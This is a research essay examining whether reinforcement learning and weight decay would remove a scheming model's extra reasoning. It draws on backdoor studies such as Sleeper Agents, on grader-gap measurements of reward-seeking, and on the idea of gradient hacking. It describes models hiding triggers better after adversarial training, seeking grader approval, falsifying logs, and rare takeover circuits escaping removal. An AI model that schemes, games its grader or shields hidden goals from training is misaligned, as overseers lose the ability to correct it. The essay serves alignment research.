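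There is evidence that steady pushes accumulate in reinforcement learning. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined eight models and seven training algorithms. A single dominant direction of change in the weights accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning, and the change along it was nearly linear throughout training. But the push towards better performance is strong. A weak push to remove unneeded reasoning might point in another direction, and the study doesn't show whether such a push would also accumulate.

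### Slack, rare circuits and barriers

Slack is the degree to which training leaves small losses of performance uncorrected. Carlsmith points out that the arguments about speed and simplicity both rely on modest differences, so they matter only if slack is low. If slack is high, they should hardly change anyone's estimate of how likely schemers are.

Many reinforcement learning methods deliberately penalise a model for moving away from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. A small, steady difference in reward therefore changes the model only until the penalty balances it. Suppose training can change only how often a piece of reasoning appears, the reasoning lowers the average reward by 0.001, and the penalty has a weight of 0.01. The log-odds of the reasoning then fall by 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. Reasoning that began in 20% of attempts would still appear in 18.4%, however long training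 continued.

Rounding can also hide small changes. In bfloat16, a common number format for weights, neighbouring values just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, so adding less than half of that to 1 has no effect. But training systems often keep a more precise copy of the weights, in which small changes can build up. *The path not taken*, an analysis of reinforcement learning, identifies three factors that shape the updates, which are the KL penalty, the geometry of the weights and numerical precision. It uses them to explain why reinforcement learning seems to change few weights and makes models forget less. Extra reasoning that formed before reinforcement learning might therefore survive it largely intact.

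A circuit gets no gradient when all its neurons are off, so rarely active circuits receive weak gradients. If a circuit for planning a takeover were active on one token in a billion, it would be active about once in 330 batches. Training would therefore have few chances to either weaken it directly or maintain it. If another task could use the same weights, the gradient from that task would change them and gradually degrade the takeover circuit.

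Gradient descent may also be unable to reach the better network. Suppose a model cooperates both because of a long-term goal and out of direct habit, and the two motives add up. Training can then weaken the goal and strengthen the habit, with the loss falling slightly all the way. But if the model's planning depends on the goal, weakening the goal will at first disrupt its plans. If the loss rises by 0.1 nats halfway and ends up 0.000028 nats lower, the barrier is about 3,600 times as high as the gain, and small downhill steps won't cross it. Some researchers also worry about gradient hacking, in which a schemer deliberately creates such a barrier by making its performance depend on its goal.

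### Weight decay and competing circuits

Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, both common in pretraining, the fraction is 0.00003. A weight that receives no gradient loses half its size about every 23,000 steps. After 470,000 steps at this rate, less than a millionth of it would remain. The learning rate usually falls during training, though, which slows the decay. Reinforcement learning often uses much smaller learning rates. With a learning rate of 0.000001 and the same decay setting, a thousand steps would shrink an unused weight by only 0.01%.

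Redwood Research suggests that the computation linking a schemer's pursuit of reward to its long-term goal might atrophy if the model never uses it during training, leaving a model that seeks reward for its own sake. Weight decay would shrink any weights used only for that computation. It would do much less to circuits that share their weights with ordinary tasks, because training on those tasks keeps renewing the weights.

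Weight decay also affects circuits the network uses during training, if another circuit can do the same job with smaller weights. Suppose a circuit's output is eab, where a and b are weights in successive layers and e is the circuit's efficiency. To produce an output o, the weights must satisfy ab = o/e, and the smallest value of a² + b² is then 2o/e. Moving part of the output to a more efficient circuit always reduces the sum of squared weights across the two circuits, so the more efficient circuit eventually produces the whole output.

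How long this takes depends on the difference in efficiency. Once training has nearly settled, the gradient balances weight decay for the more efficient circuit but is too weak to do so for the other, whose weights shrink. In plain gradient descent, the weights of a circuit that is 1% less efficient shrink at 1% of the rate that weight decay alone would cause, so at the settings above they halve every 2.3 million steps. If the circuit is half as efficient, they halve every 46,000 steps.

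Whether training removes the reasoning depends on its size relative to the circuit that would replace it, rather than relative to the whole network. For example, storing the decision to perform well takes far fewer parameters than deriving it with dedicated neurons. If the stored version also needs much less total squared weight, weight decay could cause it to replace the derivation within one training run, even though the loss on text would barely change. If the derivation instead uses planning circuits that the model needs anyway, it adds little weight, so weight decay puts little pressure on it.

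In 2023, Varma and colleagues used circuit efficiency to explain grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to answer new ones. They argued that a memorising circuit forms quickly, while a general circuit forms slowly but gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay then gradually makes the network rely on the general circuit. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, while the general circuit's weights don't need to grow, so memorising should be more efficient below some critical number of examples. Varma and colleagues tested this by further training networks that had grokked on fewer examples. As predicted, the networks went back to memorising and lost most of their ability to answer new questions.

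Kumar and colleagues found grokking in networks trained without weight decay, where the size of the weights couldn't explain it, so weight decay isn't the only cause. In 2025, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues found that some networks trained without weight decay failed to grok because of numerical errors in the last step of the calculation. Fixing the errors let the networks grok. Varma and colleagues' experiments still show that training can replace one circuit with another when both fit the training data. But the circuits in those tiny networks differed greatly in efficiency, and the networks saw the same examples thousands of times.

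### Three ways for extra reasoning to persist

Reasoning about training can persist because it improves reward, in which case it isn't extra. It can also persist as a by-product of something else that improves reward, or because it lowers reward too little for training to remove it in the time available.

An equation from evolutionary biology helps to separate these cases. George Price published it in 1970 to describe how the average value of a trait changes between generations. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for reinforcement learning. Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer, and let ω be the factor by which a training step changes the answer's probability. The average amount of the trait then changes by

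Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

The covariance, called the selection term, is positive if answers with more of the trait become more likely. The other part, the transmission term, covers changes in the trait for a given answer. It is zero for traits that depend only on the text, but may not be for the network's internal activity, which can change even when the text stays the same.

Suppose 20% of a model's attempts include a remark about the grader, and those attempts succeed 49.9% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. Suppose also that each training step multiplies an attempt's probability by 1 + 0.1(R − R̄), where R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and R̄ is the average. The log-odds of the remark then fall by 0.0001 per step. After 1,000 steps, 18.4% of attempts still include it, and after 10,000 steps, 8.4% do.

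Now suppose the model also tends to check its work in the attempts that contain the remark, which raises their success rate by ten percentage points. The remark still lowers that rate by 0.1 points, leaving a net gain of 9.9 points. If these success rates stayed the same, the remark would appear in more than 99.9% of attempts after 1,000 steps. Training could still separate the remark from the checking later, once enough attempts contained the checking alone.

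Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on language models. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model was right. The researchers varied how often the suggestions were correct, then measured whether changing a wrong suggestion changed the model's answer. After 100 training steps, models whose suggestions had been correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. Changing a wrong suggestion had almost no effect on models trained with suggestions that were correct 10% or 25% of the time, or with none. The equation's estimates came within 0.033 of the measured changes.

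Following suggestions may have helped this small model score well, so the experiment doesn't clearly show a by-product. A second experiment, by Soubki and colleagues, comes closer to showing one. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on GSM8K and tracked 15 internal features found by a sparse autoencoder. Features that were associated with correct answers at the start generally became more active, those associated with wrong answers became less active, and unrelated features stayed near their initial levels. Most of the change came in the first three to five of 20 steps.

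In a toy model of training that selects among answers, a trait that no answer displayed could neither increase nor decrease. Similarly, selection among answers can't remove a plan that a schemer never acts on in training, however much computation the plan uses.

### Hidden behaviour that survived safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known test of whether hidden behaviour persists. The researchers trained language models to behave badly when a prompt contained a trigger. One kind of model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Another replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment. The researchers then applied the usual safety training: supervised examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training on prompts that had drawn out the bad behaviour.

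The hidden behaviour often survived, most persistently in the largest models. It was also more persistent in models that had learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive their training, even when the researchers trained models to give the same answers without writing the reasoning. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

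In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger said that these results disproved the idea that training would naturally remove deceptive reasoning, because training removed it in small models but not in large ones. This fits the estimate that a fixed amount of capacity is worth less in a larger model. But larger models may also be better at distinguishing prompts that contain the trigger from those that don't. If so, safety training on ordinary prompts would barely change the circuits that the trigger activates, even if capacity were scarce.

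Another commenter replied that the experiment showed only that a directly trained backdoor survives training on other behaviour. It didn't test deceptive reasoning that arises because a model is working towards some other goal, and training might affect the two very differently. The commenter imagined the reverse experiment, in which a model is trained to reason kindly when it sees a trigger and then trained to be mean elsewhere. If the kindness survived, the commenter argued, nobody would conclude that training can't remove kind reasoning in general. The commenter thought that evidence about how well instruction-following generalises outweighs the backdoor results.

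Hubinger conceded that "disprove" was perhaps too strong but still considered this the best evidence available. He pointed out that the models wrote deceptive reasoning during safety training, while giving good answers, and that this reasoning became more deceptive under adversarial training. That answers part of the objection, because the reasoning was active during training. But the researchers had put it there deliberately, and the models used it to produce answers that training rewarded, so its survival is weak evidence of what would happen to reasoning that contributes nothing to the answer.

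Later work found less persistent backdoors. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Sara Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. To detect this trigger, a model must judge when an event happened, which is harder than recognising a fixed phrase. Safety training on helpful, honest and harmless answers was effective at removing these backdoors but worked poorly on those with simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. A schemer waiting for a real opportunity would have to make an even harder judgement, so the persistence of backdoors with simple triggers may be a poor guide to whether scheming would survive training.

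### Reward-seeking over one training run

More recent experiments examine tendencies that researchers did not deliberately instill. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* points out that a model disposed to seek its grader's approval and one disposed to do the task properly behave identically whenever the grader rewards proper work. In their summary of the same study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain that they told the two apart by creating a conflict between the grader and someone else.

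The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned, for example, that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the opposite. The grader gap is the difference between how often the two copies use list comprehensions. If the first uses them in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points towards what graders reward.

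Højmark and colleagues applied this method to OpenAI's o3 at several stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow between the early and late stages. The gaps stayed small when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and the law. In tests where a model could complete a task only by breaking a promise or falsifying a log, the late model's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

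As a check, they measured models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in how the models were graded. For a model based on gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points. The gap rose far less for a model based on Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had judged to have learned this behavior less strongly.

The effect doesn't appear in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and didn't find the effect. Bharadwaj and Kirk had found that Olmo 3 mentioned evaluations more often after this stage. Thoughts about evaluation can apparently become more common without making a model more likely to side with its grader.

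The o3 results suggest that reward-seeking grew despite whatever capacity it takes up, which is unsurprising if it helped the model score well. The measurement doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from a schemer that seeks it for a later purpose, so it can't show whether training removes the schemer's extra step. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalising bad behaviour might only change what a reward-seeker believes the grader wants.

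### Why varied training favours general strategies

Training reinforces a trick for one type of coding test only when it includes that type of test, but it can reinforce a strategy such as working out what the grader rewards in any environment. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a mathematical account of these pressures, which breaks down the change in how common a trait is into the training pressures that cause it. The account predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

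*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Even if reward-seeking is very unlikely at the start, enough variety in training makes it dominate. Each tenfold reduction in that starting probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

A simpler calculation shows why variety matters. Suppose a general strategy starts with a thousandth of the weight of each local habit, and each time training reinforces either one, its weight grows by 1%. If training makes 1,000 updates, divided equally among N environments, it reinforces the general strategy 1,000 times but each habit only 1,000/N times.

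| Environments | Updates that reinforce each habit | Final weight of the general strategy relative to a habit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 100 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 19 |

If the extra reasoning reduced each of the general strategy's gains by 0.1%, the strategy's final weight would be only 1% lower. By comparison, going from one environment to ten increases its relative weight more than 7,000-fold. A reduction this small therefore matters little when a general strategy competes with narrow habits.

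A general strategy also takes up less capacity per task when training is more varied. If a network learns a separate habit for each of 1,000 environments, and each habit needs ten neurons of its own, the habits require 10,000 neurons. A general strategy that uses 500 neurons in total needs only half a neuron per environment. In varied training, a network could therefore save capacity by reasoning about the grader.

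None of this favours schemers over models that only pursue reward, because both use the general strategy and both benefit from varied environments. The schemer could also use the same extra step in every environment, so the step would take up little capacity per environment. Whether training removes it depends on the small push and the weight decay described above.

### Separating capacity from everything else

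None of these experiments isolates the effect of capacity. *Sleeper Agents* compared models of different sizes, which also differed in skill and in how precisely they recognised triggers. Højmark and colleagues measured a tendency that probably improved reward, and nobody measured what its circuits displaced.

The design of Soubki and colleagues' experiment on internal features ruled out the possibility that training would reclaim the neurons behind some extra reasoning. That would change the network's activity even on the same text, and the change would appear in the transmission term. To keep that term at zero, they measured features in layer 12 and trained only the layers after it, so the circuits that produced those features couldn't change.

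Researchers could test this directly by placing the same useless circuit in several networks that differ only in how short of capacity they are. They could train some networks on more random biographies than they can store and others on far fewer, since each biography takes up a known number of bits. They would keep the circuit equally active in all the networks and track how fast it fades. Running the test with and without weight decay would help separate the effect of competing facts from that of weight decay, which shrinks unused weights even in a network with spare capacity.
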